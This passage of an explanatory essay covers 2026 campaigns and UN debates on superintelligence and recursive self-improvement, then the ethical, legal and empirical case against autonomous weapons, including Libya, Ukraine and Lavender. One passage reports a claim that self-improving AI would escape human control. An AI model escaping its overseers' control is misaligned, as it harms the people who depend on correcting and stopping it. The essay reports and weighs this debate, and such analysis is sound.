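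Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls support. When the autumn survey found that only 5% of Americans favoured the current unregulated development, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% must include people who had no opinion. The institute found that a smaller majority, 64%, wanted development to wait.

### The United Nations in September 2026

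World leaders talked about AI more than ever at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. It came up in 128 of 194 national statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats and called for "responsible pacing" of AI.

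Donald Trump used the word "superintelligence" more than any other leader, and said it was now the official name for AI. Borenstein (2026) notes in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence". Trump compared those who fear AI to those who fear climate change, and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use, but also wanted every region to develop its own.

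The most concrete proposal came from Finland and Norway. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on September 21 with 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation of companies' models before release, and wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They did not ask for a pause or ban, and the institution they described could not stop a training run. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading laboratories are, was among the first signatories.

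Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, supported common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Campaigners welcomed the attention but found the proposals weak. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop of machines designing better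 machines. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, worried that governments might protect the companies from lawsuits in return for cooperation. He also asked for investment in hardware that can verify how a country uses its chips, without which China and the United States would have little reason to trust each other's promises.

In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a group of civil society organisations pointed out that companies set their own limits on recursive self-improvement, measure their own progress towards them and judge whether they have crossed them. The organisations want governments to agree on a common threshold that outsiders can check, and to open negotiations on it immediately. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people had asked for international limits on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and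 AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, but three months before that deadline campaigners were still asking governments to start negotiating.

### The campaign against Anthropic

In November 2026 Tegmark and Aguirre signed a public statement condemning Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) names other signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The signatories want to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its bid for technological dominance. Tegmark called the company the "most guilty" of all, because its executives publicly warn that self-improving AI could cause human extinction while telling investors that it gives them a competitive advantage.

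Much of the evidence is solid. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause and did tell investors that Claude writes over 90% of its code. The appeal to scientific authority is weaker. Aguirre writes that "most experts" believe self-improving AI would escape control and threaten billions of lives, but neither the surveys of AI researchers nor the Cambridge paper on an intelligence explosion supports that much certainty.

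Targeting Anthropic might also lead another company to conclude that it is safer to tell outsiders less. Several of the institute's strongest facts come from essays that Anthropic published and from METR, which Anthropic had voluntarily given access.

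## What is the case against autonomous weapons?

Opponents of autonomous weapons make four main arguments: that machines cannot follow the law of war, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the people they kill, that killing by algorithm violates human dignity, and that the weapons would spread cheaply and make wars easier to start. Only the dignity argument would clearly still apply to a machine that worked perfectly under perfect rules, and it is also the hardest to prove. Despite the slogan "ban killer robots", most campaigners now propose a treaty that would leave many autonomous weapons legal.

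### From Sheffield to Geneva

In *Robot wars are a reality*, an August 2007 column for The Guardian, Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, accepted that a remote-controlled drone raises the same ethical questions as any air strike, since a pilot decides to fire. But he was terrified by the prospect of leaving that decision to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He asked for international legislation and a code of ethics. His objection was originally conditional, since according to Scientific American he proposed a global ban only until the weapons could comply with the rules of war.

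In 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics, with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. It took a much larger organisation, Human Rights Watch, to get governments' attention. Its 50-page report *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban them in advance. Two days after the report came out, the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09.

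Seven non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on April 23, 2013, having agreed to form a coalition at a meeting in New York the previous October. Several of them had helped to win treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they hoped to do the same for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Our campaign and call to action* (2013) describes the original demand as a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The coalition has since grown to more than 300 organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Amnesty International and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, sit on its steering committee, and its donors include the city and canton of Geneva.

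Since 2015, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to set limits on autonomous weapons, and in May 2021 it recommended banning some of them. Armed forces take its opinion unusually seriously because it helps train them in the law of war and has to maintain relations with all sides.

### What the researchers and founders signed

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, announced the first big open letter on autonomous weapons on July 28, 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Steve Wozniak signed it. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) put the initial signatures at over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. When the count stood at 20,171, the Future of Life Institute classed 2,981 of the signatories, or about one in seven, as researchers. The total on the institute's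 *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) later reached 34,378.

The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording is narrower than most news reports suggested. It does not cover a ship's defence against missiles, which is not offensive, and the signatories expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Unlike Sharkey, they mainly feared an arms race that would end with autonomous weapons becoming "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and they said little about whether the machines would break the law. They also admitted a professional interest in stopping others from tarnishing their field and provoking a public backlash against AI.

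In August 2017 the founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the Geneva talks take place. The letter had 116 signatories from 26 countries, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons* (2017). They included Musk, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Clearpath Robotics in Canada was the only company that had formally called for a ban before then, according to Future of Life Institute (2017).

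The second letter, Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), never mentions a ban. In it, the founders implore states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The call for a ban was in the press release. World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) pointed out this difference, even though its headline says the experts called for a ban. Some founders may have wanted a ban and others only some rules, but the letter doesn't show how many held each view.

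The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, July 2018) was the first of the three documents to commit its signatories to anything. They declare that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. They promise to "neither participate in nor support" work on lethal autonomous weapons at any stage, from development to sale and use, and they call on governments to pass laws against them. Future of Life Institute (2018) counted over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories when the pledge was announced in Stockholm, and the total is now 5,218. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, signed as an individual. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't define "support", so a company that sells general-purpose software to an army could argue that it has kept its promise.

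### Can a machine obey the law of war?

International humanitarian law requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. It also has a rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics argue that both duties require judgment about a particular situation, whereas a machine can only compare sensor data with a target profile prepared beforehand. They don't believe any profile can cover everything that happens in a war.

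Sharkey imagined a robot killing a little girl because she pointed her ice cream at it to share. In 2007 computers had trouble picking out a cow in a barnyard scene, and that part of the argument is now out of date. But the law often depends on what people intend, which cameras can't see directly. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them for his own profit, he remains protected from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, which might look identical, he is participating in the fighting and soldiers may attack him while he does it.

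Surrender is just as difficult to recognise, because there is no agreed way to do it. States disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a wish to talk. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. The ICRC says that a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers might leave no survivors, and that fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors is a war crime in its own right, known as denying quarter.

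Whether an attack is proportionate can change after the weapon is launched. Suppose an operator launches a drone to find and destroy tanks by itself. A tank that is alone in a field at launch may be next to a school bus when the drone finds it an hour later, or the battle may be over and the tank no longer worth destroying. The ICRC therefore holds that a commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is realistic only if the area is small, the time short and the targets predictable. Sharkey describes picking the munition that will do the least damage around a given target as the easy problem of proportionality, and a computer may well be better at it than a person. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack in the first place.

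Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has made the best-known case for the other side. His research for the US Army was probably the project that Sharkey mocked in 2007 as an attempt to give robots a conscience. In *Ethical robots in warfare*, Arkin (2009) argued that robots without fear, anger, frustration or a wish for revenge could ultimately behave more humanely than soldiers. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against coded rules and blocks any attack that breaks one.

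He supported his low opinion of human conduct with the army's own figures. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that people should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. These figures are a strong reason to compare flawed robots with real soldiers rather than ideal ones.

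However, a robot will hold its fire only if its owners want it to. An army that has paid for a large number of armed robots may program them to shoot first, particularly against an enemy that does so. Arkin would use the weapons only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms and defending a perimeter, and mainly in intense wars between states, where he expects fewer civilians. He has also backed a moratorium until the machines meet the legal standard. The ICRC reports that most armed forces already use autonomous weapons only against targets like missiles and radars, in places without civilians. Sparrow, who wants a prohibition, accepts in *Robots and respect* that limiting the weapons to narrow settings answers much of the worry about telling targets apart. The remaining disagreement is largely about using the weapons against people, since clearing a room means deciding whether the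 person in it is surrendering.

Modern AI models can take in far more context than a list of heat signatures and shapes, which may help Arkin's case. But the ICRC also argues that a weapon is unlawful if its user cannot understand, predict and explain its effects, and it applies this especially to complex swarms and to systems that keep learning after activation. A large learned model may catch context that a simple, predictable profile misses, but it may also be impossible to explain. Human soldiers can't be fully explained either, and engineers might reply that thorough testing is enough, but the tests would have to resemble a real battle, with an enemy trying to fool the machine.

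Better machines could defeat the argument as Sharkey first made it. The ICRC's version is more resistant to technical progress because the ICRC reads existing law as placing these duties on human beings, so that even a faultless machine could not take them over from a commander. States could still rewrite that law, so this objection is more legal than moral.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

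Robert Sparrow published the best-known version of the responsibility argument in 2007, in a paper called *Killer Robots*. He started from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asked who would be responsible if a machine that makes its own choices bombed a column of soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers could not predict what it would do after it had learnt from experience, and they may have warned the army of this. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concluded that nobody is responsible and that using such a weapon is therefore wrong. He compared the robots to child soldiers, who are independent enough to act unpredictably but not mature enough to bear the blame.

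The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they deploy. Even the ICRC, which is critical of these weapons, insists that a human always makes the decision to launch one and remains accountable for whether the attack is lawful. A commander who deploys a weapon that mistakes one bus in fifty for a troop carrier can fairly be said to have chosen to risk other people's lives.

Turning this into a conviction is harder. War crimes generally require intent, or at least some awareness of what will happen, and a commander who relied on successful official tests may have had neither. The law also punishes commanders who fail to stop their subordinates' crimes, but a robot can't commit a crime for them to stop. Human Rights Watch worries that the law would therefore lose some of its power to deter. A legislature could make commanders strictly liable for whatever their machines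 do. This would make commanders more careful, but Sparrow would consider it unfair to them.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the premise that responsibility is the crucial question. Engineers build bridges knowing that a very small proportion will fail, and people accept this if the standard is high enough and the danger is fairly shared. They think a killer robot could likewise be permissible if it exposed civilians to no more risk than a fair standard allows, even if some deaths were nobody's fault. Wars already include such deaths, for instance when a missile's guidance fails. But the comparison with bridges is imperfect, because the people who cross a bridge generally benefit from it, while the civilians under a drone may belong to the other side and have had no say in the standard.

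Sparrow's argument applies best to highly independent machines and barely applies to a drone that spends an hour searching one valley for one type of tank. The legal version of the argument depends on current law, which could change, and the moral version amounts to an objection about dignity.

### Is it worse to be killed by an algorithm?

Peter Asaro, who teaches at The New School in New York, is a spokesperson for the campaign, according to Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). In a 2012 paper he argued that taking a life is justified only if someone has weighed the reasons for it and understood what a human life is worth. He argued that a computer does neither, because it only processes signals. He compared the decision to kill to a criminal trial, which would lose its point if a machine produced the verdict, even if the machine were usually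 right.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, took up the idea in a report to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. He wrote that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, he also raised many other objections and called for national moratoria. The Stop Killer Robots campaign bases the same objection on how these weapons use data. A weapon that attacks people has to represent them by proxies such as weight, heat or movement. The campaign's *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) calls this dehumanising whether the victim is a civilian or a soldier. The Catholic Church also appeals to dignity, for its own reasons.

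The obvious objection is that war has never been dignified. A gunner fires a shell at a map reference and kills a conscript he will never see or think about. It is hard to explain why the conscript suffers a greater indignity if software chose the map reference, and the conscript may not care. If the machine would also have spared some civilians whom the gunner killed, their families might not accept that dignity required a human gunner.

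Defenders can answer that someone at least considered whether to shell that place at that moment, and could have refused. This is true, but it shows the conscript little respect. Defenders can also point out that most states have banned landmines set off by a person's footstep, although they did so mainly because the mines maimed civilians after wars had ended, and less out of concern for dignity.

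Sparrow examines the problem more candidly than most supporters of a ban. In *Robots and respect*, he argues that even enemies owe each other a minimum of respect as human beings, and that sending a machine to kill them fails to show it. But he concedes that the argument works best if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention, like the rules for treating the dead. Conventions can still bind people, and nobody excuses mutilating a corpse on the ground that it feels nothing. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a prohibition, but admits that its basis is weaker than critics of these weapons have sometimes claimed.

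His concession exposes a tension in the overall case. When campaigners talk about dignity, they say that the machine decides who dies, while the Red Cross lawyers say that the commander always decides, never the machine. Both can be true in some sense of "decide", but anyone who uses both arguments has to explain which sense is meant. Dignity is still the one clear objection in principle among the four. It persuades people who already feel that something is wrong with a machine hunting a human being, but there is little in it to persuade those who don't.

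### Easier wars and cheaper weapons

The 2015 letter acknowledges that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but warns that this would make governments more willing to go to war. Sharkey (2012) describes a coming "factory of death and clean-killing" in which rich countries fight at little risk to themselves. The 2018 pledge adds that it may be hard to tell who sent a machine, and a government that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back.

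This argument also applies to body armour, field hospitals and cruise missiles, which all reduce the number of its own soldiers a country loses in war, yet hardly anyone wants to ban them for that reason. A defender of the argument has to say that autonomous weapons differ in degree, because they could remove almost all the danger to a country's soldiers and let a few people conduct a large attack. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the risk to soldiers restrains governments, and leaders have started many wars expecting heavy losses on their own side.

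The fear that autonomous weapons will spread is easier to assess. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and enormous factories, while autonomous weapons need cheap parts and software that anyone can copy. The letter's signatories expected major powers to mass-produce autonomous weapons, which would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds police as likely users. It warns that police use of anti-personnel versions would probably be incompatible with human rights law, since police may use force only as a last resort.

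Sceptics reply that terrorist groups would ignore a ban, and that a hostile government might sign it and cheat, which would be easy if a software update could turn a legal drone into an illegal one. Countries that complied would then face weapons they had agreed not to use.

Campaigners answer that treaties have greatly reduced the use of chemical weapons and landmines, even though some governments have ignored them. ICRC (2026) stresses the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before the weapons were widely used. A treaty can help even if not everyone obeys it, because it can stop arms companies from mass-producing a weapon and keep it out of the official stocks that often supply black markets. This is a sensible answer to the Kalashnikov problem in particular, because that rifle spread around the world from state factories.

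Earlier weapons bans are weaker precedents than campaigners would like. Blinding lasers were never very useful, so armies gave up little by agreeing to ban them. Landmines are useful, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty against them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion. Autonomous weapons may be more useful than either, and people can build them from hobbyist drones and freely available vision software, without a state factory. A treaty would probably slow their spread among governments but do much less to keep them from small groups.

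Both halves of this argument are contingent, though only better rules could answer them.

### When a person approves the target

The arguments against autonomous weapons carry over unevenly to decision-support systems, where an officer may have only seconds to approve or reject each target.

The legal argument also applies if the officer lacks the time or information to check the proposal. An officer with an hour and access to the video can notice that the man on the screen is surrendering, but one with ten seconds and a coloured box around the man is mostly relying on the software. Psychologists have long found that people trust automated advice too much, particularly under pressure. An officer using the same system can therefore meet the legal duties on a quiet day and fail to meet them during an offensive.

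Sparrow's argument hardly applies, because there is now an obvious person to blame, but blaming that person may be a different injustice. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The dignity argument is harder to apply. A human being has formally decided on the death, but if the decision took ten seconds, it is doubtful whether anyone weighed the reasons in Asaro's sense, and the software has still turned a person into a pattern of data. Decision-support software does not by itself make wars easier by taking soldiers out of danger, but it does let an army attack many more targets with the same staff, and it is as easy to copy as any other program.

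Campaigners have been cautious about extending these arguments to other military systems. Stop Killer Robots treats autonomous weapons separately so that it can lobby effectively for a treaty, and the ICRC leaves decision-support tools out of its legal paper. This is understandable, since even fewer armed forces would support a treaty that covered every targeting computer. But a state could then sign the treaty and keep using a system in which tired officers approve a list of targets. The coalition seems aware of this gap. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes new work on a "pipeline of harm", which begins when somebody collects a person's data without consent and ends when an algorithm targets that person.

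### Ban some, regulate the rest

The campaign no longer asks simply for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* starts from a definition about as wide as the Red Cross's. Two kinds of autonomous weapon would be illegal:

- weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, for example because nobody can limit where or how long they operate, or because they can change their type of target during a mission without human approval
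- weapons that use sensors to target people, even under human control.

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules meant to keep people in control of them. Users would have to understand how the weapon works and the place where they intend to use it, well enough to predict its effects.

A drone that attacks one model of tank in a small area for an hour could therefore be legal. It would become illegal if it could leave that area for a week or attack lorries. A drone that recognised human beings would always be illegal, even if an operator watched the video and could call off each attack. Legal attacks could still kill people, since tanks have crews. The campaign accepts this in its advisory note because the target profile represents a vehicle, not a person. The rule is workable and follows the landmine treaty, which bans mines triggered by people but not those designed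 for vehicles. But it fits the argument from dignity less well, because no human being considered the lives of the tank's crew either.

The ICRC proposed almost the same structure in 2021, with somewhat stricter limits on what stays legal. It would restrict targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel full of soldiers is a military target only while they are staying there, and a machine launched in the morning may not detect that they left at noon. The ICRC would also confine the weapons to places without civilians and require effective supervision, with a way to switch them off. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated the call for the two prohibitions. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that they did not call for a blanket ban. The draft that states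 were then discussing in Geneva did not include the prohibition on targeting people, and the ICRC asked them to add it.

This division has two political advantages over the 2013 demand. Armies could keep the missile defences they rely on. They would also give up little, because, as the campaign points out, few of them make much use of sensor-based weapons against people without a human decision. The second advantage will disappear if armies start using such weapons more in this way.

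### What the polls show

Public opinion has some legal relevance because of the Martens Clause, which diplomats wrote into the law of war in 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects people by appealing to the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence of that conscience. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes a meeting about whether the clause could allow machines power over life and death.

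The campaign has commissioned several international surveys from the polling company Ipsos. In the one published in early 2021, which covered 28 countries, 62% of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. The figures from 26 countries two years earlier were almost the same (61% and 22%). The most common reason for opposition, given by about two-thirds of opponents, was that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This is also the argument that philosophers find hardest to defend. Roughly half of opponents worried that the weapons would be unaccountable.

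An earlier poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in 2013, found 55% of Americans opposed and 26% in favour. But these surveys asked about the weapons in isolation, and Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's policy on them, suspected that the answers would change if people were given reasons to support them. In two experiments published in 2016, he told some American respondents that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons, or that using them would protect American troops. Support rose significantly in both cases. Many people who say that a machine should never kill apparently make an exception when it would save their own side's soldiers, though Horowitz did not show that their objections were insincere. All of these surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which made armed drones a familiar sight on the news.

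## Have the predictions about autonomous weapons come true?

The researchers and founders who signed the 2015 and 2017 letters were right that autonomous weapons would soon be feasible and that armies would race to build them. They were partly right about mass production and speed. Nobody has documented the black-market sales or ethnic killings they feared. They also missed the biggest change, which is that most of the growth has been in decision-support systems, where a person still approves each target.

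| Forecast | Verdict in late 2026 | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible within years | Borne out | Firm against radars, weaker against vehicles, unknown against people |
| Cheap and mass-produced | Partly borne out | Firm on the number of drones, weak on how many choose their own targets |
| A global arms race | Borne out | Firm |
| Sale on black markets | Not borne out | No known case, though a sale could go unnoticed |
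| Use for assassination | Not borne out | In the known cases, a person decided |
| Use against an ethnic group | Not borne out | No known case |
| War faster than people can follow | Partly borne out | Firm on the pace, weak on how well people kept up |

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

If autonomous weapons are defined broadly, the first forecast had already come true when it was made. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives at any air-defence radar it detects. The 2015 signatories were thinking of something harder to build, and gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit certain criteria and kills them.

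The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, seemed to be the kind of weapon the warnings had predicted. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that in 2020 forces allied with the Tripoli government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, using remotely controlled drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Several newspapers concluded that a robot might have killed people autonomously for the first time.

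The panel's report does not establish this. It does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 acting alone, and a drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one. Some journalists took the report's "significant casualties" to be fighters, but the panel was referring to air-defence systems. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised machine learning for use against vehicles and people, but it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

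Outsiders may never be able to tell whether a Kargu-2 was used autonomously in Libya. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the Red Cross, Rešlová quotes the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who said that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The same difficulty affects the evidence from Ukraine.

### Ukrainian and Russian drones

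Both armies jam radio links, so a drone often loses its operator just before it reaches the target. One remedy is software that finishes the attack. The operator marks a target on the video, and the drone locks on and flies into it, even if the target moves and the radio fails (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). Deliveries of 50,000 such drones to Ukraine began in July 2026, with German funding. Another Ukrainian manufacturer has prepared a similar module for mass production (Khomenko and Frolova, *Ukraine to Mass-Produce “Last Mile” Smart Drone System*).

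These weapons are not autonomous under either the American or the Red Cross definition, because a person chose the particular target. The operator can't call off the attack once the link is lost, but this is also true of an artillery shell after it is fired.

The American-made Hornet is harder to classify. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded its manufacturer. If the software decides which truck or fuel tank to hit, this is probably the largest use of AI-guided autonomous weapons so far. But it may only recognise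 an object that planners picked beforehand, which would make the Hornet closer to a cruise missile than to the weapons described in the letters.

The available accounts differ on how autonomous Ukraine's drones are, and neither comes from a neutral source. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones follow pre-programmed routes, and that operators still steer some of those sent against valuable targets. Ukraine's defence ministry has described long-range drones that an operator flies to a target area, where onboard computers take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026)).

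Russia's nearest equivalent is the V2U, which can reportedly use AI to find and strike targets. Nearly everything known about it comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) includes the caveat "if these reports are true". Operators can also fly it manually, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

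Autonomy has also failed in combat. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies turned instead to drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect. Ukraine received 374,000 of these drones in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received more than 92% of that number again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). A person steers a fibre-optic drone all the way to the target, so jamming makes autonomy less inevitable than people often assume.

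### Cheap drones, an arms race and smuggled chips

The signatories were right that the parts would be cheap. The V2U runs on a $249 computing module sold to students and developers, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Drones in general have become as common as the Kalashnikovs to which the letter compared autonomous weapons. Ukraine counted 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by its small attack and bomber drones in 2025 (Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026)). By September 2026, drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to a former defence minister quoted in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

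People piloted most of those drones, however. The 2025 total averages about 205,000 successful strikes per quarter. Even if every one of the 10,000 Hornets chose its own target and hit it, they would account for about 5% of one quarter's strikes. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived", though she thinks hundreds or thousands of them could be operating within a few years.

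There is little doubt that the predicted arms race has begun. According to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, President Zelenskyy has cited internal Russian documents that show plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions. He has an interest in stressing the threat, but Ukraine's own purchases suggest that both sides are racing. It is impossible to test whether a ban could have prevented this, as the signatories hoped, but two countries fighting a major war might well have ignored one.

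The known illegal trade carries ordinary electronics to a state under sanctions, whereas the forecast was that finished weapons would leak from states to terrorists. Smugglers label Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and post it to Russia in small parcels through shell companies. American investigators put this trade at about $17 million in 2023, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. A terrorist group in most countries would not need smugglers, because it could buy the same hardware in a shop.

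### Assassination and ethnic killing

In November 2020, Israeli agents killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun mounted on a parked truck. The New York Times later reported that a sniper in another country fired the gun while watching video over a satellite link, and that software adjusted the aim for the link's delay. The strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, were part of a campaign that used AI for targeting and intelligence, according to HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*. Governments are evidently willing to use AI in assassinations, but there is no sign in either case that a machine chose the victim, which is what the letter warned about.

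There is no known case of an autonomous weapon selecting people by ethnicity. Israel's targeting software processed data on almost everyone in Gaza, nearly all of them Palestinian, but it looked for suspected militants. If the software misidentified people, that is a different wrong from the selection by ethnicity that the letter warned about.

### Lavender in numbers

Lavender is the best-known decision-support system of the Gaza war. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the war's first weeks officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

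Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how the software probably works from a presentation and a book by Israeli officers. It starts with people whom the army already suspects, learns what their data have in common, and searches the rest of the population for similar patterns. Each person gets a score, and officers choose the score above which someone may become a target. Sharing a chat group with a suspect can raise the score. So can frequently changing phones or addresses, which many civilians do in a war.

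Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10%. The figure came from checking a random sample of the system's results, according to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site. It must mean that about one in ten of the people marked was wrongly marked. It can't mean that the system marked one in ten innocent people, since Gaza has roughly half a million adult men and the total would have exceeded 37,000. The arithmetic is then simple:

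- 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked.
- 37,000 × 20 seconds = about 206 hours to review the whole list, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer.

The twenty-second figure comes from one officer, who said he used the time mainly to check that the target was male. That check catches only the errors in which the system marked a woman. It would miss a man who had inherited a militant's old phone, for example. If one in ten of the errors were women, which is a guess, the check would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 men wrongly marked, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 9%.

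Properly checking a name would mean reading the intelligence behind it. At half an hour each, 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for fifty officers working ten hours a day. That is slow for an army at war but possible, which suggests that the army chose short reviews for speed.

Nobody has published how many of the people marked were attacked, so the 3,700 are not a death toll. The errors could also have killed more people than that, since the army often struck suspects at home with their families, according to Abraham's sources. The error rate doesn't count relatives who died beside a correctly identified militant.

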